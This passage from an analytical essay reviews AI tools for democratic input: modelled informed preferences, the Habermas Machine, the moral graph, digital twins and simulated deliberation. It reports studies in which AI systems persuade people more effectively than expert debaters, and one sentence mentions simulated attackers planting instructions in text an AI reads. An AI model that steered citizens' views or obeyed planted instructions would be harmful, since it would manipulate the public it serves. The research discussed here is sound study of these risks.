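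His example is Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, in which 48.1% voted to remain. He used a survey of 2,194 people from the following year, 1,467 of whom gave complete answers. When he set everyone's knowledge to the maximum, estimated support for remaining rose from 49.4% to 54.5%. He dropped two of the survey's six knowledge questions because they were too easy, so being fully informed here means having the top score on the other four.

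He also tried other versions of the model. The estimate was 55.7% without party identity and union membership, and 51.9% when he added a measure of authoritarian attitudes. Remain had a majority in all three versions, but the size of the effect ranged from 2.5 to 6.3 points, which would be enough to decide many close votes. He suggests averaging several reasonable models, though people would still have to agree on which ones are reasonable.

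Choosing what to hold constant partly means deciding which characteristics make someone the person they are. If the model held nothing constant, it would predict the views of an average informed person rather than Joan's. If it held all of her attitudes constant, it could not predict any change. Ahlstrom-Vij would hold her party and religion constant but not her authoritarian attitudes, because learning about politics early in life might have stopped those attitudes from developing. This is plausible, but much the same could be true of party and religion. If Joan had grown up reading about politics, she might have joined a different party.

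His appendix lists knowledge and the background characteristics as separate predictors and does not mention interactions between them. In a model without interactions, greater knowledge shifts everyone in the same direction, here towards Remain. Such a model cannot show that a group would become more favourable to leaving, which is the mistake the analyst made in the invented example. Adding all the interactions would raise the number of quantities to estimate from 67 to about 130, which would require at least 1,300 people by the rule of thumb he cites. His sample is only just larger than that. He would not use a model as complex as his own for electorates of fewer than 1,000.

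Keeping a universal franchise also does not give everyone an equal say. In the invented example, the estimate for group A depends entirely on its informed quarter. If support among the uninformed members of group A rose from 60% to 90%, actual support among the whole public would rise from 47.5% to almost 59%, but the estimate would stay at 45%.

With more levels of knowledge, the result can be stranger. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of people who score 0, 0.5 and 1, and the analyst fits a straight line through their average levels of support, *s*₀, *s*₀.₅ and *s*₁. The model's prediction for the group with full knowledge is

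−(1/6)*s*₀ + (1/3)*s*₀.₅ + (5/6)*s*₁

The first term is negative, so if support among the least informed rises by six points, the estimate falls by one point. Someone who fails the quiz could therefore hurt a candidate by voting for him. An analyst could avoid this result by estimating each level of knowledge separately, but then the least informed would have no influence. Either way, the procedure violates Dahl's criterion of voting equality and seems to be epistocracy.

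### Real preferences and regret

Ahlstrom-Vij's main reply to such worries is that a person's real preferences are the ones she would have if she were informed. Modelled democracy would then give people what they really want, even when it goes against their votes. He imagines someone who supports a policy to reduce immigration because she wrongly believes it will help the economy. If she learns the truth, she will regret her choice, and more strongly than she would regret a stranger's identical choice. He thinks this is because she let herself down by acting against what she really preferred all along.

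A simpler explanation for the difference is that she is responsible for her own vote and not for the stranger's, so she may feel guilty about not checking the facts. She could feel this way even if her preferences had changed. The example also involves one false belief about one policy, which makes it easy to say what she wanted all along. The model raises a score on a general quiz rather than correcting particular false beliefs, and nobody asks Joan whether she endorses the result.

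The influence of political leaders is also a problem for the account. On Zaller's theory, the best-informed citizens are also the best at recognising and following their own side's position, so a simulated informed public might be more partisan rather than wiser. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that it would be more polarised, but argues that informed people use leaders who share their basic values as specialists, much as a patient relies on a doctor. This defence is reasonable when the leaders are trustworthy, but when they are wrong, as many once were about racial science, the method may predict that an informed public would be more mistaken than the real one.

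Estlund worries that some unknown bias might accompany knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if critics can name the bias, analysts can build a better model, and if they cannot, they are demanding certainty. He argues that no electoral system could meet that standard, since ordinary elections also suffer from low turnout, technical faults and voter suppression. He is right that certainty is too much to ask, but critics can still object that officials could not check a simulated result as they can an election, by recounting ballots and investigating complaints that people were turned away.

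Ahlstrom-Vij also recognises that people may reject a result if they feel that nobody listened to them. He would replace the ballot with a long face-to-face interview about each voter's knowledge, preferences and reasons, and he cites research suggesting that people will accept decisions they dislike if they feel heard. But that research concerns decisions that went against people's stated views. People might feel less heard if officials listened carefully to them and then told them they really wanted something else.

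The interview might encourage Joan to learn more about politics, as Ahlstrom-Vij hopes, because she may want to find out what she really prefers. But learning more would barely change how the model counts her. Suppose she studies the defence tax for a month, gets every question right and votes against it. If 70% of similar people with perfect scores support the tax, the model will still count her as about 70% in favour. Her own vote has only a tiny effect on the estimate, even though she now has the highest knowledge score the model can assign.

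## AI systems that help people reflect: the Habermas Machine and the moral graph

Some AI systems ask people what they think, show them something in response and let them revise their answers, rather than estimating what they would think if they knew more. Two such systems appeared in 2024. The Habermas Machine drafts a statement that a divided group can endorse, and the moral graph records which values people consider wiser in a particular situation.

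### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the Habermas Machine, an AI system they built at Google DeepMind. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The machine works like a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes a settlement. A group usually has five members, who spend about 15 minutes on a question and never speak to one another.

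1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving her opinion and her reasons.
2. A language model reads the paragraphs and writes 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16, judging by what she wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner. The machine repeats the process to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these winners themselves, and their rankings determine which one goes forward.
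6. Each member writes a critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to produce new statements in the same way.
7. The members rank the new statements and then choose between the best of them and the earlier favourite.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. Suppose Joan's group is discussing the extra penny of income tax. Statement A supports the tax, B opposes it, and C supports it only if the government protects health spending. The model predicts that two members would rank the statements A-C-B, two would rank them B-C-A, and one would rank them C-A-B. C beats A by three votes to two and beats B by the same margin, so C wins, although only one member puts it first.

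An earlier version of the system estimated how strongly each person liked a statement and combined the scores. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, explains that people could gain influence over such a system by exaggerating their feelings. Rankings give them less room to exaggerate.

### What the experiments found

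To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly when the researchers accounted for length.

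The machine outperformed the amateur human mediators only modestly. The comparison also covers only first drafts, because the mediators had no chance to revise their statements after hearing critiques. The machine's clearer advantage was speed, since it took seconds and the humans took several minutes.

The researchers then asked whether groups became less divided. They scored each group by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side of an issue from the percentage on the larger side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. In three samples totalling 1,692 people, the score rose by about eight points on average. When one person in a three-to-two group switches from the smaller side to the larger, the score rises by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first sample, the share of groups that were unanimous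 rose from 23% to 39%.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups became no less divided. But groups that preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's converged by a similar amount, which suggests that a good compromise text brings people closer together whoever writes it.

Participants said their view had not changed in 60% of discussions. Yet in 67% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. These figures must overlap, so in at least a quarter of discussions people reported no change of view but preferred the group's wording. The machine may have helped them say what they already thought. They may also have liked a polished text better than something they had written in five minutes.

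The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, somewhat more often than the minority side, which grew in 20% to 26%. Minority views still had at least proportional weight in the statements. Tessler and colleagues measured this by using a language model to place each text on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their views had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the critiques.

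### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of these participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more representative sample, the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine.

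| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not move at all.

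Four of the five positions are more popular on the left, so the machine may have steered people. Every group used the same model, and a slant in it would push them all the same way. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side moved further towards agreement, and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring, but the test measures only which side a statement was on, and a statement in the exact middle can still contain one side's best argument and the other side's worst.

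The assembly had no expert witnesses and no fact-finding stage. According to the sample documentation in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the machine does not inform participants and is meant for people who are already informed. Its makers accept that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed group statement. Judged by Dahl's criterion, it gives people a chance to learn what others think but little chance to learn what a policy would do.

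The experiments also did not apply two of Yankelovich's tests. Participants rated their positions immediately before and after each session, so the results do not show whether the changes lasted a week. They also rated each position separately, as at America in One Room, so they never had to choose between goals. The selection rule may even favour statements that avoid trade-offs. "Britain must be properly defended, and everyone should pay a fair share" would probably do well in Joan's group, because no member has to give anything up to endorse it.

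### Critics and successors

Several critics question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's 2025 argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation organised to produce consensus. On Volpe's reading, a system that optimises for consensus may interfere with people's freedom to work out their own positions. The same paper describes Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for.

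Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They point out that a group statement can describe several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. This is a good reply when the statement makes clear who disagrees about what. But participants rated whether they personally agreed with the statement, and those ratings cannot show whether they supported the same policy or only thought the statement described their disagreement fairly.

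Other objections concern the people taking part. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post about the experiment, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Members of a Habermas Machine group never meet, so Joan could not question the soldier's mother as she might at a Deliberative Poll. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the group will be unrepresentative even if the machine is fair.

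In the 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues present AI mediation as a possible way out of Fishkin's "trilemma", the difficulty of achieving mass participation, political equality and serious deliberation all at once. They tested groups of at most five, though newer models could process a thousand opinions at once. A member of a group of five can see that her critique changed a sentence, but with a thousand members, most critiques would leave no visible trace in a 126-word statement. People might then reasonably doubt that they had deliberated rather than just submitted their opinions.

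Larger groups would not save their members any time either. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants in such systems must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate in their place, so its system is one of those that answer on behalf of absent people.

### The moral graph

The Habermas Machine searches for a position that people can share, while the moral graph starts from the values behind their positions. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman developed the moral graph at the Meaning Alignment Institute to decide how a chatbot should answer morally difficult questions (*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024).

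In the moral graph, a value is something a person looks for when choosing and cares about for its own sake, a definition that follows the philosopher Charles Taylor. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second check expresses a value, because it reflects what she wants from the friendship.

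Each participant in the study chose one of three messages that a chatbot might receive: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and a question about which weapons the January 6 rioters had used. An interviewer based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If participants answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asked what good thing the rule protected, when they had lived by it themselves, or whom they admired for living by it and what that person would pay attention to. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to, which participants could edit until they were satisfied. For example, a card might call for the chatbot to help the girl find people in her life with more experience. By the end, 97% of participants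 had a card.

Participants then compared values. The researchers call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first value might capture what really mattered about the second, or it might balance the second against other concerns. Since this is hard to judge in the abstract, GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

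If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context. For example, participants thought it wiser to help someone articulate her own understanding than to give her a list of different viewpoints. The values and arrows together make up the graph.

To find the best values, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if other high-scoring values have arrows pointing to it. If some people find A wiser than B, and others find D wiser than A, both judgments raise D's score.

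It also gives some arrows far more influence than others. Suppose A has arrows from six other values and D has only one arrow, from A. In the standard version of PageRank, D still ranks narrowly ahead, and A would need a seventh arrow to overtake it. If a misleading story persuaded people that D was wiser than A, the resulting arrow would outweigh six sound comparisons.

### What 500 Americans thought of it

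Klingefjord and colleagues ran the process with 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgments.

Afterwards, 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and people who had begun with ideological slogans were no less satisfied. The same share thought their own value had a fair position in the graph. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% had gained respect for the other participants. On questions like these, the process did better than a method in which people submit and vote on short principles for an AI model.

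The researchers also claim that the graph identifies expertise without anyone appointing experts. They counted women who had considered an abortion as experts on the first message and found 60 such interviews. The value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank scores as the researchers added more participants' judgments, although it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This evidence is suggestive but thin, because the value appeared in only 22% of those interviews, about 13 of them. The other women, who had also considered an abortion, expressed 19 different values.

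A larger difficulty is that GPT-4 wrote the stories and was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants could answer "no" or "not sure", but they never read a story in which the same person seemed to grow wiser by moving in the opposite direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. A study could test this by writing stories in both directions for every pair of values and showing each participant one of the two at random. If most participants approved of the change in either direction, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling rather than the participants' values.

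Like the Habermas Machine experiments, the study measured how people felt straight after taking part, so it did not show whether they would have chosen the same value a month later. Nor did it ask them to give anything up, since the chatbot's advice would go to a stranger. The interviews do resemble part of what Yankelovich called working through, because people have to look behind a slogan and consider how one concern balances another. But two people who value informed autonomy can still disagree about whether the state should fund abortions. A legislature has to settle that question, while the graph could leave it out, as it left out the roughly 4% of conflicts that participants could not resolve.

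OpenAI supported this work through a 2023 programme that funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and concluded that the teams shared several assumptions they rarely stated. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

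### When guidance becomes persuasion

An AI system that helps people think could also lead them to a conclusion someone else has chosen, and recent experiments show that AI systems are very good at this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved people towards the assigned position, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

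| Human persuader | Average shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly selected online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI systems' average. Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. In another experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

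The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems no longer outperformed the coached debaters.

This makes persuasion hard to tell from reflection by looking at changes of opinion alone, because Deliberative Polls and Choice Questionnaires also change minds by giving people information. A short chat with an AI system moved people by 13 or 14 points out of 100. Republicans' views on refugees moved further at America in One Room, but most of the other changes reported earlier from that event were smaller. The two studies covered different countries and issues, so the comparison is rough. For a proper comparison, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a persuasive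 chat, a balanced chat or a group discussion of the same question, and survey them all again months later.

The cases differ mainly in who chose the direction. The persuaders had a conclusion to argue for, while a Deliberative Poll gives the opposing side equal time. The Habermas Machine aims at agreement but not at any particular policy. Each story in the moral graph study presented one value as wiser than another. If Joan's council used a chatbot to explain the defence tax, residents could ask someone to rerun the same conversations with the arguments for and against in reverse order, or with another company's model. If people's conclusions depended on the order or the model, they would reflect the chatbot more than the residents' own views.

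### Safeguards

One possible safeguard would be the limits on length and speed that Hackenburg and colleagues imposed. These reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, but it was still as persuasive as a coached world-class debater. They also reduced how much people could learn, which is a drawback if the purpose is to help citizens understand the issue better.

It is unclear whether preventing the system from using personal information would work better. A chatbot that knows about the hip operation could use it to frighten Joan, but the evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and another in which tailoring made little difference and most of the persuasive effect came from facts.

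An AI system can also help people discuss a subject without offering its own opinions on it. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested an assistant that suggested ways to word messages in divisive political conversations. Users could accept, change or ignore its suggestions. Their partners reported better conversations, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. The suggestions did not change anyone's policy positions. This is the best evidence here that an AI system can improve a discussion without steering it toward a conclusion. However, such an assistant does nothing to correct a false belief about what a policy costs.

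Tessler and colleagues propose building principles of fairness into the Habermas Machine's design and monitoring whether the system follows them. Because the voting rule is a separate part of the machine, the public could inspect it and choose a different one, for example to give minorities more weight. The two language models are much harder to inspect. The tests for political slant were run on models from 2023, and anyone who rebuilt the machine with a more persuasive model would need to repeat them. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing GPT-4's stories with accounts of how real participants changed their minds. The stories would then no longer be invented, but someone would still choose which ones people read.

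### Accepting a decision after losing

Even a carefully considered public decision has losers, and a government needs them to comply. Political scientists call their acceptance of the decision "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could increase this consent by showing people the experiences behind other people's views.

Researchers randomly assigned 181 Americans to four groups. The first group did a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and their views on work, and then used an interactive map of the other interviewees. The second group did only the interview, the third used only the map, and the fourth did neither. Everyone voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for hiring domestic workers.

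A language model read each interview and predicted the person's support for the proposal, which determined that person's place on the map. The predictions were right 82% of the time on average. Users had to look at three people, with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to them describe their experiences in their own voices. Users who had done the interview could also correct the prediction about themselves. This is a simple form of ratification, in which a person accepts or corrects a view that a system has attributed to her.

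The researchers then told every participant that the decision had gone against them. Compared with people who saw no map and did no interview, those who used only the map scored 0.71 standard deviations higher on trust in the outcome and 0.77 higher on understanding how the decision came about. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically differ.) Their willingness to comply was 0.34 higher, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). They also said they had learned much more about the topics, but neither their measured support for the policies nor their certainty changed significantly.

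So people can become more accepting of a decision without coming to agree with it, which is what losers' consent requires. But the result should also worry anyone who treats trust as evidence of a fair process. These decisions did not come from a real vote. The researchers selected the interviewees on each map so that their average predicted support matched the outcome, which meant that supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but hearing their own recording convinced them that the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine, but the researchers had chosen which ones to show to fit the outcome, and a dishonest government could do the same.

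The interviews had less effect than Ahlstrom-Vij might have hoped when he proposed replacing the ballot with a long conversation. People who did only the interview felt 0.51 standard deviations more heard but did not trust the decision significantly more. The map also raised trust much less among people who had done the interview, by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so reacted worse when the decision went against them.

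Several participants wanted to vote again after listening to the others, and one said they might change some of their answers. The design did not allow this because people voted before they saw the map. A real consultation could easily reverse the order or hold a second vote.

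## AI systems that predict what people would say

The Habermas Machine predicts how the members of a group would rank its draft statements, but the members then rank the best drafts themselves. Other AI systems use their predictions in place of people's actual answers. Researchers call a language model that imitates a particular individual a "digital twin."

A digital twin of Joan could try to predict what she would tell a pollster about the defence tax this evening, or what she would say after studying it. Most of the evidence concerns the first kind of answer.

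### How a model imitates a person

To predict how a person would answer a survey question, a researcher gives a language model the question and a description of the person, and instructs it to answer as that person would. Researchers call this conditioning the model on the person's data. The description can be a few demographic facts, the person's answers to hundreds of other questions, or the transcript of a long interview. The model stays the same, so researchers can simulate someone else by changing the description.

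To predict a person's answers, researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means adjusting its internal parameters, using other people's answers to the same questions. Fine-tuning resembles the regression estimates described earlier because both use other people's answers to estimate how opinion varies with background.

### Interviews with a thousand Americans

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of describing people to a model. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated all three.

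The model had to predict each person's withheld answers to 150 survey questions. The researchers dropped any question that overlapped substantially with the interview. The figures below come from a revised version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
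| Model with demographics | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographics alone, the model did barely better than predicting the most common answer for everybody. Giving it the interview helped considerably, though much of the interview was unnecessary, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers removed 80% of each transcript at random.

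The original version of the study reported 85% accuracy. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' agreement with themselves. By that measure, the best twins in the revised version reach 92%, but predicting the most common answer for everyone reaches 75%, so most of the score requires no knowledge of the individual. The twins closed about two-thirds of the gap between that simple rule and the participants' own consistency, which is a more informative result.

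A model's accuracy can also exceed a person's self-consistency. In the earlier example, someone who answers "yes" 87% of the time gives the same answer twice only 77% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 87% of the time.

The interviews did not improve predictions in the economic games, where none of the twins was more accurate than simply predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act when money is at stake. Yankelovich had a similar worry about people who agree to a tax rise in a survey.

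### Brazilian policy proposals

César Hidalgo, who studies collective learning, has proposed that citizens could train software agents to represent them on individual policies, instead of having to accept a candidate's whole programme. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested whether such agents could predict people's choices. They used 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, which 267 volunteers had made on a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro.

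The researchers fine-tuned six language models on half of the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from only their demographics and political orientation. The best model predicted 77% of the choices correctly and GPT-3.5 predicted 70%, compared with 50% by chance. The models usually did better than guessing that people always prefer their own candidate's proposals. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where that method can't be used.

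The predictions were particularly useful for extending a small sample. The real choices of about 13 participants gave a poor estimate of each proposal's popularity among all 267, with an *R*² of about 0.30 (1 would be a perfect match). Adding predicted choices for about 50 more people raised the *R*² to about 0.75. The benefit shrank as the real sample grew. The comparison covers only these volunteers, so it does not show how well the method would estimate opinion in Brazil.

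All six models predicted the choices of left-wing participants better than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of college-educated participants better than those of the rest. Some predictions also depended on which proposal came first in the question. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a thesis that reprints the Brazilian study, also examines the risk of deliberate interference. It simulates attackers who try to amplify some opinions or suppress others by planting instructions in the text that an AI system reads.

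### Digital twins and new questions

Peng and colleagues used digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. In an earlier test, these twins had matched participants' answers 88% as accurately as the participants matched their own when asked again. The researchers invited the same people to join 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job, and the twins answered the same questions.

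The researchers measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's, relative to the range of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, but random answers scored 0.629 and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, which was not significantly worse than the twins with all 500 answers.

The additional answers did help the twins reflect how people differed from one another. Suppose Joan rates a tax 2 out of 7 and her neighbour rates it 4. Twins that rate it 3 and 3 are each off by one point, and so are twins that rate it 3 and 5, but only the second pair correctly shows that the neighbour likes the tax more. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers measures how well the twins reflect such differences. It averaged 0.20 across the outcomes, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. It was lower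 for political questions, and other models and settings raised the average only to 0.23.

Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They expressed more willingness to pay taxes for better health care than the people they modeled, so a government that relied on them might underestimate resistance to the cost. They also tended to answer factual questions perfectly. A twin may therefore not predict what Joan thinks now or what she would think after studying the issue, because it combines her background with knowledge she does not have.

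The revised study by Park and colleagues reports more favourable results. Twins built from both interviews and survey answers gave the same answers as the person they modelled 73% of the time and the same answers as a generic model 64% of the time, so they had captured something specific to that person. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 2.7 percentage points, down from 6.9 with demographics alone. It was no larger than the gap in how consistently those groups answered when they took the survey twice.

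The newer model may explain part of the difference between the studies. The questions also differed. Park and colleagues predicted answers to an established survey from other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues chose a wide range of new tasks. Joan's tax question falls in between, since it resembles ordinary survey questions but concerns a proposal nobody has asked her about.

### Filling in missing votes

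Online consultations already use such predictions. On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants write short propositions and vote on one another's. Nobody can vote on every proposition, so the platforms estimate some of the missing votes, a task researchers call preference inference. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid et al., 2026) tested several methods on 14 consultations. In the largest, 54,421 people cast 892,273 votes on 4,366 propositions about the future of Europe, so more than 99% of the possible votes were missing.

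A method can predict individual votes well and still distort the collective result. If 80% of participants support a proposition and a model predicts that everyone does, its predictions will be right 80% of the time but will show unanimous support. Equal accuracy for every group does not prevent such distortion. Lequeu and colleagues imagine one group that supports a first proposition and opposes a second, and another group with the opposite views. A model that predicts 50% support for both propositions in each group is equally wrong about both groups, but it hides the disagreement between them.

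The researchers therefore measured the effect on the result in three ways. After a model filled in the missing votes, they checked whether each proposition's approval rate stayed within the 95% confidence interval from the real votes. For each proposition, they also found the group whose approval rate the model got most wrong, then averaged these errors across propositions. Finally, they checked whether the same clusters of people with similar votes still appeared.

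Accuracy was a very poor guide to the approval rates. Differences in accuracy explained about 5% of the variation in how many approval rates stayed within their confidence intervals, and 13% of the variation in the errors about political groups. No method kept 95% of the approval rates within their intervals in any consultation. Even the best method was off by an average of 21.7 percentage points for the group it estimated worst.

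These measures may exaggerate the problem. If a proposition's real votes come mostly from enthusiasts, a good model should predict an approval rate different from the observed one, possibly outside the confidence interval. The group errors come from three consultations, two of which averaged only about six votes per proposition. With so few votes to test against, one wrong prediction can change a group's approval rate greatly. The weak connection between accuracy and distortion is still a good reason to test both before a government uses inferred votes.

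### Predicting a change of mind

Few studies compare a model's predictions with how people's views changed in a real deliberation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It uses a deliberative poll that a South Korean committee held in 2017 on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built AI agents from 498 respondents' answers to the first survey, had the agents discuss the issue, and compared the results with the panel's surveys at three points. The agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed, even though the committee's report has been public since 2017 and the models could have encountered the outcome in training.

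Jang and colleagues also simulated discussions among invented Korean citizens, which show that a deliberation can look realistic without being a good prediction. Six agents, three on each side of a policy question, spoke in turn for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and two other language models judged that the agents responded to one another more as the discussion went on. But with five of the six models tested, the groups' final positions were nearly the same on average when each agent could see only its own earlier remarks. Asking the main model the question again, with no discussion, changed 16% of its answers. Reminding the agents of their starting positions sharply reduced the number who changed sides.

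Nearly half of the respondents to the Dutch Choice Questionnaire changed their minds without talking to anyone. So the agents' changes of opinion without discussion would not be a fault if people behaved the same way in the same conditions. The mismatch with the real Korean panel is stronger evidence against the simulation, but it concerns one issue in one country. A model that directly forecast each person's final answer might also do better than one that simulated a discussion.

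*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used records of 500 online group discussions, in which 1,974 people answered a logic puzzle before and after talking. The simulated groups agreed more than the human groups did. The puzzle has a correct answer, and a model may converge on a solution differently than it would on a tax policy. Still, the result suggests that a simulation could hide disagreement that would survive a real discussion.

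The five experiments in the study by Park and colleagues provide indirect evidence about deliberation, because they tested how people respond to different situations. The best twins were good at predicting which effects would be larger, but they exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. If the same happened with deliberation, a model might correctly predict that a briefing on hospital waiting lists would reduce support for defence spending, but predict a fall of 25 points when the real fall was 5.

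### A fair test

Researchers could test predictions of considered opinion at a Deliberative Poll on the defence tax. Before the event, they would interview the participants, ask them to rate the tax from 0 to 10, and record a model's forecast of how each person would rate it after the event. They would then compare the forecasts with the ratings people gave afterwards. A week later, they would ask for the ratings again to see how much people's answers vary. An invented example with four participants shows how the comparison would work.

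| Participant | Before | After | A week later | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Amir | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Beth | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Carl | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The average rating after the event is 5.5, and the average forecast is also 5.5. But the model misses each person by 2 points, while predicting that nobody would change misses by 1.25 points on average. Researchers can express this as a skill score:

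skill = 1 − (model's average error) / (average error of predicting no change)

A perfect model would score 1, and a model no better than predicting no change would score 0. This model scores 1 − 2/1.25 = −0.6, so the government would learn more about these individuals from their original answers than from the model's predictions. The model would be better if the government needed only the average.

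It can be hard to predict people's views after reflection more accurately than by assuming they won't change. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), real people discussed policy with language models in 4,088 conversations. Their ratings on questions from America in One Room moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale, so predicting no change would have missed by less than a point. The participants did reflect, but the study measured how the conversations influenced them, not whether a model could predict their views.

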